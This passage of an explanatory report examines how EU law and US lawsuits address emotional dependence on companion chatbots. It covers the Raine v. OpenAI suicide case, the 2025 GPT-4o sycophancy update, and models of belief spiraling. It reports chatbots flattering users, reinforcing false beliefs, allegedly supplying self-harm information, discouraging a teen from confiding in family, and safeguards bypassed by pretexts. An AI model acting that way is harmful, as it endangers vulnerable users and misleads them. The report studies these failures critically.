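Harm only has to be reasonably likely, which makes the causal link easier to establish. A regulator with good evidence that the chatbot's design makes many users dependent would not need to prove that the chatbot isolated this particular man. But the Commission excludes harm from outside factors that a provider could not foresee, such as events in a user's personal life that lead to depression. Providers could offer that explanation for almost any lonely user, and one user's chat log would seldom be enough to refute it.

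### Children and other protected groups

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but it does not mention a manipulative technique, impaired judgment or a decision. The European Commission explains the difference by noting that people in these groups already have less capacity to make informed decisions and protect themselves. For them, the omission removes the condition that is hardest to meet in cases of dependence.

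The 15-year-old girl who talks to a companion chatbot every night is therefore in a much better position than the two adults. The Commission considers children especially likely to become attached to AI systems. Its example is a system that simulates human emotional responses, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it, which can lead to anxiety and dependency, among other harms. It also recommends a precautionary approach when the evidence is uncertain, because a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

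Loneliness does not put the man in a protected group. The Commission reasons that anyone may be lonely, so loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation, although exploiting it may still violate Article 5(1)(a). Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count as specific situations. A chatbot that exploited a man's fears about losing his job could therefore fall under the stricter ban, while one that exploited his grief after losing his wife probably would not.

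Whether the ban covers the woman depends on her medical history. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so the ban could apply if she has had delusions for years and the chatbot exploits them. If she was well before and came to believe in the plot during the conversations, she had no such vulnerability to exploit. Teo and colleagues call this an "emergent vulnerability". They argue that the law protects people whose vulnerabilities can be identified in advance, whereas companion users may become vulnerable through the relationship itself. The Commission gives one example of belief change, a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them toward extremism, including violence, but those users already belonged to a vulnerable group before they started talking to the chatbot.

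### How far the Commission's reading goes

The broad reading of Article 5(1)(a) works best for encouragement of self-harm. The European Commission uses a chatbot that promotes self-harm to illustrate significant physical harm, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur lists such chatbots as an example of what the ban covers. The agency based its overview on the Commission's guidelines, so its list is not an independent interpretation, but it does show that a national regulator has adopted the example. The encouragement appears in the chat log, the harm is clearly significant, and the user's act of self-harm is the distorted behavior the article requires.

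Even so, an investigator would have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique. A chatbot that repeatedly urges a user toward self-harm could well meet that condition. One that fails to react when a user mentions suicidal thoughts has not clearly manipulated anyone, though the failure may be just as dangerous. A crisis protocol addresses that failure directly, but Article 5 does not mention one.

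The guidelines may do more good before a product's release than after an injury. In practice, the ban on manipulation could work much like a duty of care. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to take proportionate measures against manipulation before putting a system on the market, including safe design, technical safeguards, limits on use and user control. Only providers that have taken appropriate measures can use the exception for incidental manipulation. A company would therefore have a good defense if it tested for dependence and changed its product accordingly, but would struggle to claim the exception if it never tested.

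Any affected person may also report a suspected violation of the Act to the national authority that supervises AI products, even if they have received no refusal letter or other adverse decision. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night would therefore have more recourse than under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only automated decisions.

This reading is harder to defend for dependence in adults, though. It requires interpreting "technique" broadly, substituting another term for "decision", and relying on a notion of unhealthy attachment that the European Commission has not defined. The Commission also says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. A regulator would need an unusually strong case to apply the bans to a friendly chatbot that many adults enjoy using.

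### Teo's critique of the Act

Teo and colleagues argue that the Act treats intent, timing and relationships in ways that fit companion chatbots poorly. Theories of manipulation usually assume that someone is deliberately seeking an advantage. A chatbot learns its manner from human writing and from people's ratings of its answers, so it may learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it. Some of those ratings come from users, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

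The Act partly answers this objection. Article 5(1)(a) covers a system with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behavior, and the Commission confirms that no human needs to have intended the manipulation. But a technique that is neither subliminal nor deceptive must still be "purposefully" manipulative to be covered, and the exception for incidental behavior lets companies argue that there was no purpose.

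Teo and colleagues contrast "one-shot" harms, which have a clear threshold and a traceable cause, with harms that develop gradually. Dependence, for example, may take months to form and may affect one user but not another. They acknowledge that the Commission allows for accumulated harm, but object that it gives no guidance on assessing such harm. A regulator would have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, as researchers do, and better drafting alone would not settle those choices.

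Teo and colleagues also question whether a ban that applies from a product's first day can depend on individual experiences that vary so widely. Some people have blamed companion chatbots for deaths, and others have credited the chatbots with improving their mental health. This is a fair warning against banning such products as a class, but Article 5 instead requires a judgment about whether a particular system is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Drug regulators make similar judgments about medicines that help most patients and injure a few.

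Teo and colleagues' strongest argument is about relationships. Article 5(1)(a) treats manipulation almost like a bad sale, in which someone distorts a person's judgment and leads them to make a bad choice. Teo and colleagues object that this focus on decisions neglects the emotional side of companion chatbots, whose effects come from continued interaction. The Commission can interpret "decision" broadly, but legislators would have to amend the Act to remove the word.

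Teo and colleagues want researchers in law, psychology, computer science and ethics to develop a theory of harm for companion AI, which would establish what is harmful about it, for whom and in which contexts. They do not offer replacement wording, but they do propose the term "intimacy capitalism" for the power of companies that sell relationships by subscription. These companies could raise the price once a user is dependent, or change or end the relationship at any time. A law aimed at those practices would be easier to apply than one aimed at dependence itself, because a price rise leaves a record and a user's growing attachment often does not.

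### The code of practice for large models

The AI Act also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with those duties, lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers should assess. The definition covers strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs, including influence that may work through multi-turn conversations, so the code goes beyond checking for a single dangerous answer.

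However, the code addresses manipulation that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer following it might test whether a model could shift voters' opinions during an election. The man who has stopped phoning his brother is one person who doesn't make high-stakes decisions, and nobody has targeted him. The word "strategic" also poorly describes a model's tendency to agree with everyone, for much the same reason that "purposefully" does in Article 5, although this tendency arguably affects a very large population when millions of people use the same model.

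### Proposals for children and consumers

The Commission has since proposed two laws that deal more directly with dependence. On September 17, 2026, it presented the EU KIDS Act, which covers social media, games and AI chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 of the proposal would apply to AI companions and to general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, except for the smallest companies, continue to monitor them afterward. These duties would apply even if no decision by the child or anyone else was involved.

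Roeingh sees this as a move from regulating what a chatbot tells children to regulating how it interacts with them. He also finds the boundary hard to draw. A child may return to a companion for comfort without any obvious harm, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A chatbot may seem like a friend just because its training made it consistently warm and agreeable, and Article 14 does not expressly address training.

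The proposal would also, by default, stop these systems from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations. Memory can make a chatbot seem to know the child, and the Commission is concerned that it can reinforce harmful patterns. But without that information, a chatbot could not take into account that a child mentioned suicidal thoughts the previous evening, so the proposal makes an exception for information necessary for safety. To use this exception well, a provider would have to decide which parts of a child's conversations to keep, which requires some monitoring of them.

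Galissaire (2026) points out in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that the Commission proposed a minimum age for social media but took a different approach to chatbots. She reports a YouGov survey of 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents in France. Forty percent of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26 percent according to parents. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14 percent said they confided in it. These figures suggest that a law limited to products sold as companions would miss some of the confiding, and that parents may not know enough about their children's use to supervise it. They do not show that the children were dependent or worse off.

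Adults would have to rely on the second proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add rules on manipulative interfaces and addictive design. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A trader could violate this prohibition without causing significant harm, and the Commission could in some cases impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

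The draft's concept of vulnerability is also broader than the AI Act's. Alongside age and disability, it includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement could plausibly qualify, and perhaps severe isolation too, although the AI Act's stricter ban does not cover loneliness. The dependent man might then have a case if a chatbot pleaded with him not to cancel his subscription.

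He would have a weaker case if the chatbot had only agreed with him for three months. The Digital Fairness Act is a consumer law, and its new rules apply only to commercial practices. A plea to keep paying is clearly commercial, but a sympathetic reply about his brother may not be, and a court would have to decide whether the wording of such replies is part of an "interface". The rules on addictive design may help him more, depending on how legislators define addiction to a product with no feed to scroll.

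Early reactions to the proposal were mixed. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcomed many of its ideas but questioned its scope, its coherence and whether it would protect people effectively. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argued that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. That would be a serious flaw in a rule about dependence, because dependent users would find it hard to change the settings or stop using the service. When the proposal appeared, the European Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on it. Its rules would not apply until twelve months after it entered into force.

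## The death of Adam Raine and the lawsuits over self-harm

While EU lawmakers debate new rules on emotional dependence, families and state governments in the United States have sued under much older laws. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts for months and gave him information that he used to end his life. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and the case is pending.

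Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 to reach a trained counselor. Many other countries have similar lines.

### From homework to crisis

The most detailed public account is the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), which the family's lawyers wrote to persuade a court. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quotes Adam's chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal and later added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

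According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and to ask about universities and driving rules for teenagers. Late that fall, he wrote that he was lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT replied that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself after a loss, and offered to talk more. In December, he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts.

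The Raines allege that ChatGPT's replies became far more dangerous in 2025. From January, they say, it gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes while also suggesting that he seek help. By March, he was spending almost four hours a day on ChatGPT. In March and April, he told it that he had tried to end his life. It advised him against opening up to his mother. It also wrote that his brother knew only the side of him that he chose to show, while ChatGPT had seen everything.

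The early replies fit the idea of cumulative harm, because a sympathetic friend might have written any one of them. Many of the later replies do not fit it. Giving a suicidal child information about methods is unacceptable even once, and testing that reply alone should catch it. If the allegations are true, the case is strong evidence that safeguards failed during a user's long relationship with the chatbot, but weaker evidence that a series of individually harmless replies can lead to a death.

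### Crisis referrals and automated flags

Neither side disputes that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to seek help. OpenAI said in a court filing that ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Washington Post analyzed account data from the family's lawyers and counted 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The totals may differ because a suggestion to talk to a relative is not necessarily a warning. Adam's father also saw messages about help lines "again and again" when he read the chats, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

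The Raines object that the conversation continued after each referral. They allege that when ChatGPT resisted a question, Adam got his answer by offering a harmless reason for asking, and that ChatGPT had itself suggested such a reason earlier.

OpenAI also ran moderation software that estimated how likely each message was to contain self-harm content. The complaint gives these figures for Adam's conversations:

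| Measure | Family's figure |
|---|---|
| Times Adam mentioned suicide | 213 |
| Times ChatGPT mentioned suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flags with a score above 50 percent | 181 |
| Flags with a score above 90 percent | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |

The Raines allege that these flags never led a safety mechanism to end a conversation, notify Adam's parents or require a handover to a human, although ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. OpenAI's public statement on the case does not discuss the flags. The company's own count of referrals shows that ChatGPT responded to signs of distress many times, but the count also makes it harder to argue that the system could not recognize those signs.

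### Why safeguards can fail over months

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI acknowledged there that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period. OpenAI made this admission about the product in general and did not say that it explained what happened to Adam.

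One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far as well as on its training. After hundreds of intimate messages, their tone may influence the next reply more than the model's training to refuse.

Long use would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. If a safeguard handles 99 percent of dangerous messages correctly and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure over 377 such messages is 1 − 0.99³⁷⁷, or about 98 percent. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and if OpenAI is right that safeguards weaken in long conversations, failures will tend to cluster late in a conversation, when a user may be in the most danger.

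Scoring messages separately also hides how a user is changing. Acting only on scores above 90 percent would have excluded 354 of Adam's 377 flagged messages. The rise from two or three flags a week to more than twenty is far more alarming than most of the individual scores, but seeing it requires counting the flags over time. According to the complaint, the last image he sent, on the day he died, received a self-harm score of zero. Anyone who had read the previous month's messages would have understood the image very differently. The Raines say that OpenAI had the technology to analyze whole conversations and that such analysis "would have revealed" clear warning signs.

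They also blame OpenAI's written rules for its models, which required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm and provide crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. Assuming good intentions is sensible when a stranger asks one odd question, but dangerous if the model does so anew for each question from someone who has already said he wants to die. The family later amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had removed an earlier protection that would have ended such conversations.

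OpenAI's test results lend some support to the argument about long conversations. When evaluators gave GPT-4o, the model Adam used, one harmful prompt at a time, it scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions. In multi-turn tests, which OpenAI published with its next major model, GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent. The Raines argue that the earlier tests created an illusion of safety. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because the multi-turn test may also have used harder requests. Both tests were also far shorter than Adam's seven months of daily use.

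A company could set an alert for repeated flags, but it would then have to decide how to respond. Calling the police about a teenager who is writing a sad song could do harm, and a user who expects a report to his parents may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. The number of users involved makes the decision harder, since OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. These are reasons to design the response carefully, but they do not justify collecting hundreds of flags on one child and doing nothing with them.

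### Where a decision-based rule might have applied

Neither Colorado's SB 26-189 nor the GDPR governed Adam's use of ChatGPT in California, and similar rules there might not have helped him. OpenAI let him open an account and sold him a subscription, but decision-based laws do not protect access to a chatbot. The chatbot's advice about his mother influenced an important choice, but he made that choice himself.

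The moderation scores come closest to a consequential decision. Software was assessing a boy's risk of self-harm, and OpenAI could have acted on the result. If it had alerted the authorities because of a score, it would have made a decision with serious effects on him, and he might have had a right to an explanation and human review. The Raines complain that OpenAI took no such step. A decision-based rule could not have regulated that failure, though it could have regulated an attempt to rescue him.

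There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI considered Adam's case and chose not to intervene, so although a lawyer could call the failure to act a decision too, a reviewer would have had nothing to reconsider. The crisis protocols that some states now require avoid this problem because a user's words trigger them.

OpenAI did make consequential choices about its product. The Raines allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. Those choices affected millions of people but were not about any particular person. Decision-based laws barely cover such choices, though courts have judged manufacturers on them for decades.

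### Defect, warning, duty and causation

The Raines rely mainly on product liability and negligence, two branches of tort law, which compensates people for injuries. Neither requires the defendant to have made a decision about the injured person. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the ChatGPT cases as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology.

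Under California law, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue that ChatGPT is defective on both grounds. They say no parent would expect a homework helper to become a child's confidant and then encourage self-harm. A court can consider memory, flattery, humanlike language and constant availability together as parts of one design, without having to find a single reply that caused the harm. Design defect therefore fits cumulative harm much better than a right to contest a decision does.

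Plaintiffs often strengthen such a claim by pointing to a safer design. The family argues in its complaint that ChatGPT could have stopped conversations about suicide in the same way it already refused to reproduce copyrighted books. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because ending a conversation late at night could leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to, which is far worse than being denied a book chapter. The family's other proposals, including firm refusals to discuss methods and alerts to parents, are easier to defend because they do not require cutting the user off.

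A company can also be liable for failing to warn about dangers it knew or could have known about. The Raines argue that a warning about dependence and the limits of the safety features, beyond a notice that ChatGPT is AI, would have led them to supervise Adam. OpenAI's statement about long conversations came more than four months after his death, so it matters how much the company knew before then.

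The negligence claim concerns the company's conduct. The Raines argue that OpenAI owed a duty of reasonable care to foreseeable users and could foresee that troubled teenagers would confide in ChatGPT. They cite Altman's remark that teenagers use it "as a therapist, a life coach". The shortened testing and the unused flags matter to this claim as evidence of carelessness. On every claim, the family must also show that the defect or the carelessness was a substantial factor in Adam's death.

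Tort law has its own limits because it requires an injury that a court will recognize, so the man in the earlier examples who no longer phones his brother would probably struggle to win damages for lost closeness. The Raines have also asked the court to protect future users by requiring age verification, parental controls, warnings about dependency and quarterly independent audits. Such an order would amount to detailed chatbot regulation that applied to only one company.

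### Garcia v. Character Technologies and free speech

Legal experts told the Daily Journal that the Raine case could depend on whether the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output. If every reply counts as protected speech, a court may be reluctant to treat a reply's content as a product defect.

An earlier case had raised this question. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds.

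In May 2025, US District Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She accepted that Character Technologies could raise its users' right to receive speech, so she left the constitutional defense open. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

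This distinction helps plaintiffs who object to missing age checks or ignored warning signs. It is harder to apply to flattery, which is both a design feature and a quality of the chatbot's words. The ruling does not bind California's courts, and Conway issued it before anyone had proved the facts. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

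Other courts are still considering the free-speech argument. A woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### The dispute over what caused Adam's death

OpenAI's main defense is that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT. It claims he had shown "multiple significant" risk factors for several years, Gizmodo reports. The family's complaint partly supports this, as it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI also says he found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI's filing adds that he told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored him when he reached out to them.

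These points matter but do not settle the case, because California's test requires only that the product was a substantial factor in the death, and an injury can have several such factors. Adam's prior illness is another possible explanation for his death, but it also makes him the kind of vulnerable user whom the Raines say OpenAI should have expected.

Causation is easier to assess if each thing ChatGPT allegedly did is considered separately. If it supplied information, a court can ask whether Adam already had that information from another source. If it drew him away from his family, the court has to compare his relationships with what they would have been without it, and he may have been withdrawing anyway. If it failed to raise an alarm, the court can ask the more practical question of whether his parents would have got him help had they known in December, or in March. A court cannot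 fully answer any of these questions from the chat logs, because they do not record what he would have done without ChatGPT.

OpenAI also relies on its terms of use. According to Gizmodo, it argues that Adam needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, that its rules prohibited use for suicide or self-harm, and that he broke another rule by bypassing safety measures. These rules may affect how a court divides responsibility. But the defense is weak if OpenAI could foresee the misuse, and the company clearly expects some users to be suicidal, since it trains ChatGPT to refer them to a hotline. The prohibition on self-harm is also unlikely to protect people in a crisis, because few of them would consult the terms.

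Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, told PolitiFact that OpenAI was being disingenuous in trying to shift liability. He stressed that Adam's last conversation before his death was with ChatGPT, and that it urged him on that night. The timing is relevant evidence, though a person in crisis might also turn to a chatbot after he has already made up his mind.

Even a verdict for the Raines would not establish how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Adam's death is a "sentinel event", the term doctors use for a single serious case that reveals a possible failure in a system and calls for an investigation. If the family's figures are accurate, a chatbot could accumulate hundreds of warnings about one child without anyone stepping in. But one case cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the overall suicide rate. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would die by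 suicide if chatbots did not exist, and its referrals may have saved others. To estimate its overall effect, researchers would need to compare similar people with different exposure to chatbots. More lawsuits would not provide that comparison, because lawyers choose cases in which something went terribly wrong.

### The coordinated cases and the eight state lawsuits

At the end of January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed to coordinate Adam's case with similar suits from across California. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13. Murphy paused them all until a trial judge could take over. Coordination lets the parties share evidence about OpenAI's design and testing, but each family still has to prove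 what caused its own loss.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people or families sued on October 14, and that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law expects their cases to join the proceeding. One of the cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

On the same day, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but they share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Florida's attorney general had brought the first state case in June and is also trying to hold Altman personally liable. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) links the new suits to Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims about children's safety on social media.

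The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say the company made it overly agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and use it more. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models, which has little to do with the injuries to users.

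OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and would keep working with experts to improve them, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards. These changes may help protect children now, but they do not rebut the claim that earlier promises of safety were misleading.

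Consumer protection law, like tort law, can apply even when a chatbot has made no decision about the user. A state that sues over a misleading safety claim generally has to show that the claim was likely to deceive people. It does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which may be the hardest part of the Raines' case. The evidence could include internal test results and the company's statement about long conversations. But this approach depends on what a company has promised. A company that openly warned of the risk of dependence could keep selling the same chatbot with much less to fear from a deception claim, though states could still argue that the design itself was unfair.

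## The 2025 ChatGPT update and gradual belief change

The eight states suing OpenAI allege that it made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more. OpenAI has admitted to one episode of excessive agreeableness, but not to that motive. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Adam had died about two weeks before its release, so it played no part in his death.

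One worry about sycophancy is that a chatbot that always agrees could make someone more and more certain of a false idea without ever giving an answer that looks dangerous. Experiments show that a single agreeable conversation can make people surer that they are right. There is much less evidence that the effect builds up over months, and reports of users who developed delusions do not show how often a chatbot was the cause.

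### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, explains how the company trains ChatGPT. In the last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

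The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

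Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of everyone else. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

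The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short A/B test cannot detect a harm that takes months to develop, and in this one the flattery improved the results because people liked it. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behavior block a release, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This last change may not help much with dependence, since a man who relies on a chatbot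 instead of his brother could be satisfied with it for years.

The EU's ban on manipulation already applied when OpenAI released the update. OpenAI says the effects were unintended, but it would have struggled to invoke the exception for incidental manipulation because it had no release test for a risk it already knew about. A regulator would still have had to show that the update was reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which would have been hard because OpenAI withdrew it so quickly.

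### Why training on approval produces agreement

People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings learns to agree. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) trace this to raters' ordinary biases. People prefer information that supports what they already believe and reason toward comforting conclusions, so they may reward validation without meaning to. Dohnány and colleagues call the result a proxy failure. The thumbs-up is a proxy for what is good for the user, and a system trained hard enough on it will diverge from that goal.

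Adding a new reward signal can change which answer scores highest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her coworkers are plotting to get her fired. The chatbot could ask what evidence she has, which scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user approval, or agree with her, which scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and user approval has the rest, asking for evidence scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's share falls to 60 percent, agreeing scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though both answers and their scores on each signal are unchanged.

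Several experiments confirm that people like agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that participants trusted a sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, of which one was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged them. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 percent, and those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

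But people's preference for sycophantic chatbots has limits. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made an ordinary chatbot considerably more sycophantic and found that people enjoyed it less and thought it less useful. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and saw no trend toward more sycophancy over time. Companies may already be giving people about as much agreement as they want, though that amount isn't necessarily good for them.

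Training on user ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model may also treat a request for help as a request to confirm the user's idea, or keep to the user's story because that is the most natural way to continue the text. If the paper is right, removing the thumbs-up signal would reduce sycophancy but not eliminate it.

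The problem also extends well beyond one bad update. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases.

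### How small agreements could add up

Suppose the woman starts by thinking there is a 5 percent chance that her coworkers are plotting against her. She brings up the suspicion repeatedly, and each time the chatbot tells her that her worry makes sense. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no study has measured them.

The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. A belief with probability *p* has log-odds of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which for 5 percent is about −2.94. Independent pieces of evidence add to the log-odds, so many small influences are easy to total. Let each affirming reply add 0.1. This means the woman treats the reply as about 10 percent likelier if the plot is real than if it is not, which makes it very weak evidence. After *n* replies, her log-odds are −2.94 + 0.1*n*. Converting back to probabilities gives these results:

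| Affirming replies | Belief that the plot is real | Change from the latest reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 12.5% | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 28% | 2.0 points |
| 30 | 51% | 2.5 points |
| 40 | 74% | 2.0 points |

Over forty replies, she goes from a passing worry to a fairly firm belief, though no single reply changes her confidence by more than about 2.5 percentage points. An evaluator who questioned her before and after any one reply could easily miss a change that small.

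The example assumes that she treats every reply as fresh evidence, but the chatbot's only information about her office comes from her, so forty replies contain hardly more information than one. If she partly realized this, and each reply counted for a tenth less than the one before, the increases would never total more than 1, and her belief would level off at about 12.5 percent.

It also assumes that nobody else influences her. If a coworker explained that the closed-door meeting was about a surprise party, and this lowered her log-odds by 1, it would undo the effect of ten replies. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a mathematical study of such spirals, notes that earlier models included only a user and a chatbot, and examines whether a few well-informed, well-connected people could stop false beliefs from spreading. Isolation therefore matters for belief as well as for loneliness, because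 a man who has stopped phoning his brother has lost someone who might have disagreed with him.

Finally, the spiral occurs only if the woman keeps raising the suspicion. Someone who thinks a plot is only 5 percent likely would more often say that she is probably imagining things, and a sycophantic chatbot would agree with that too. She has to raise the worry more often than her level of belief would suggest, as anxious people do.

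*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model without that last assumption. Its simulated user starts undecided between a true view and a false one, and reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives. In each round she voices one of the views, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whichever claim best supports what she just said, inventing it if necessary. She assumes every report is honest.

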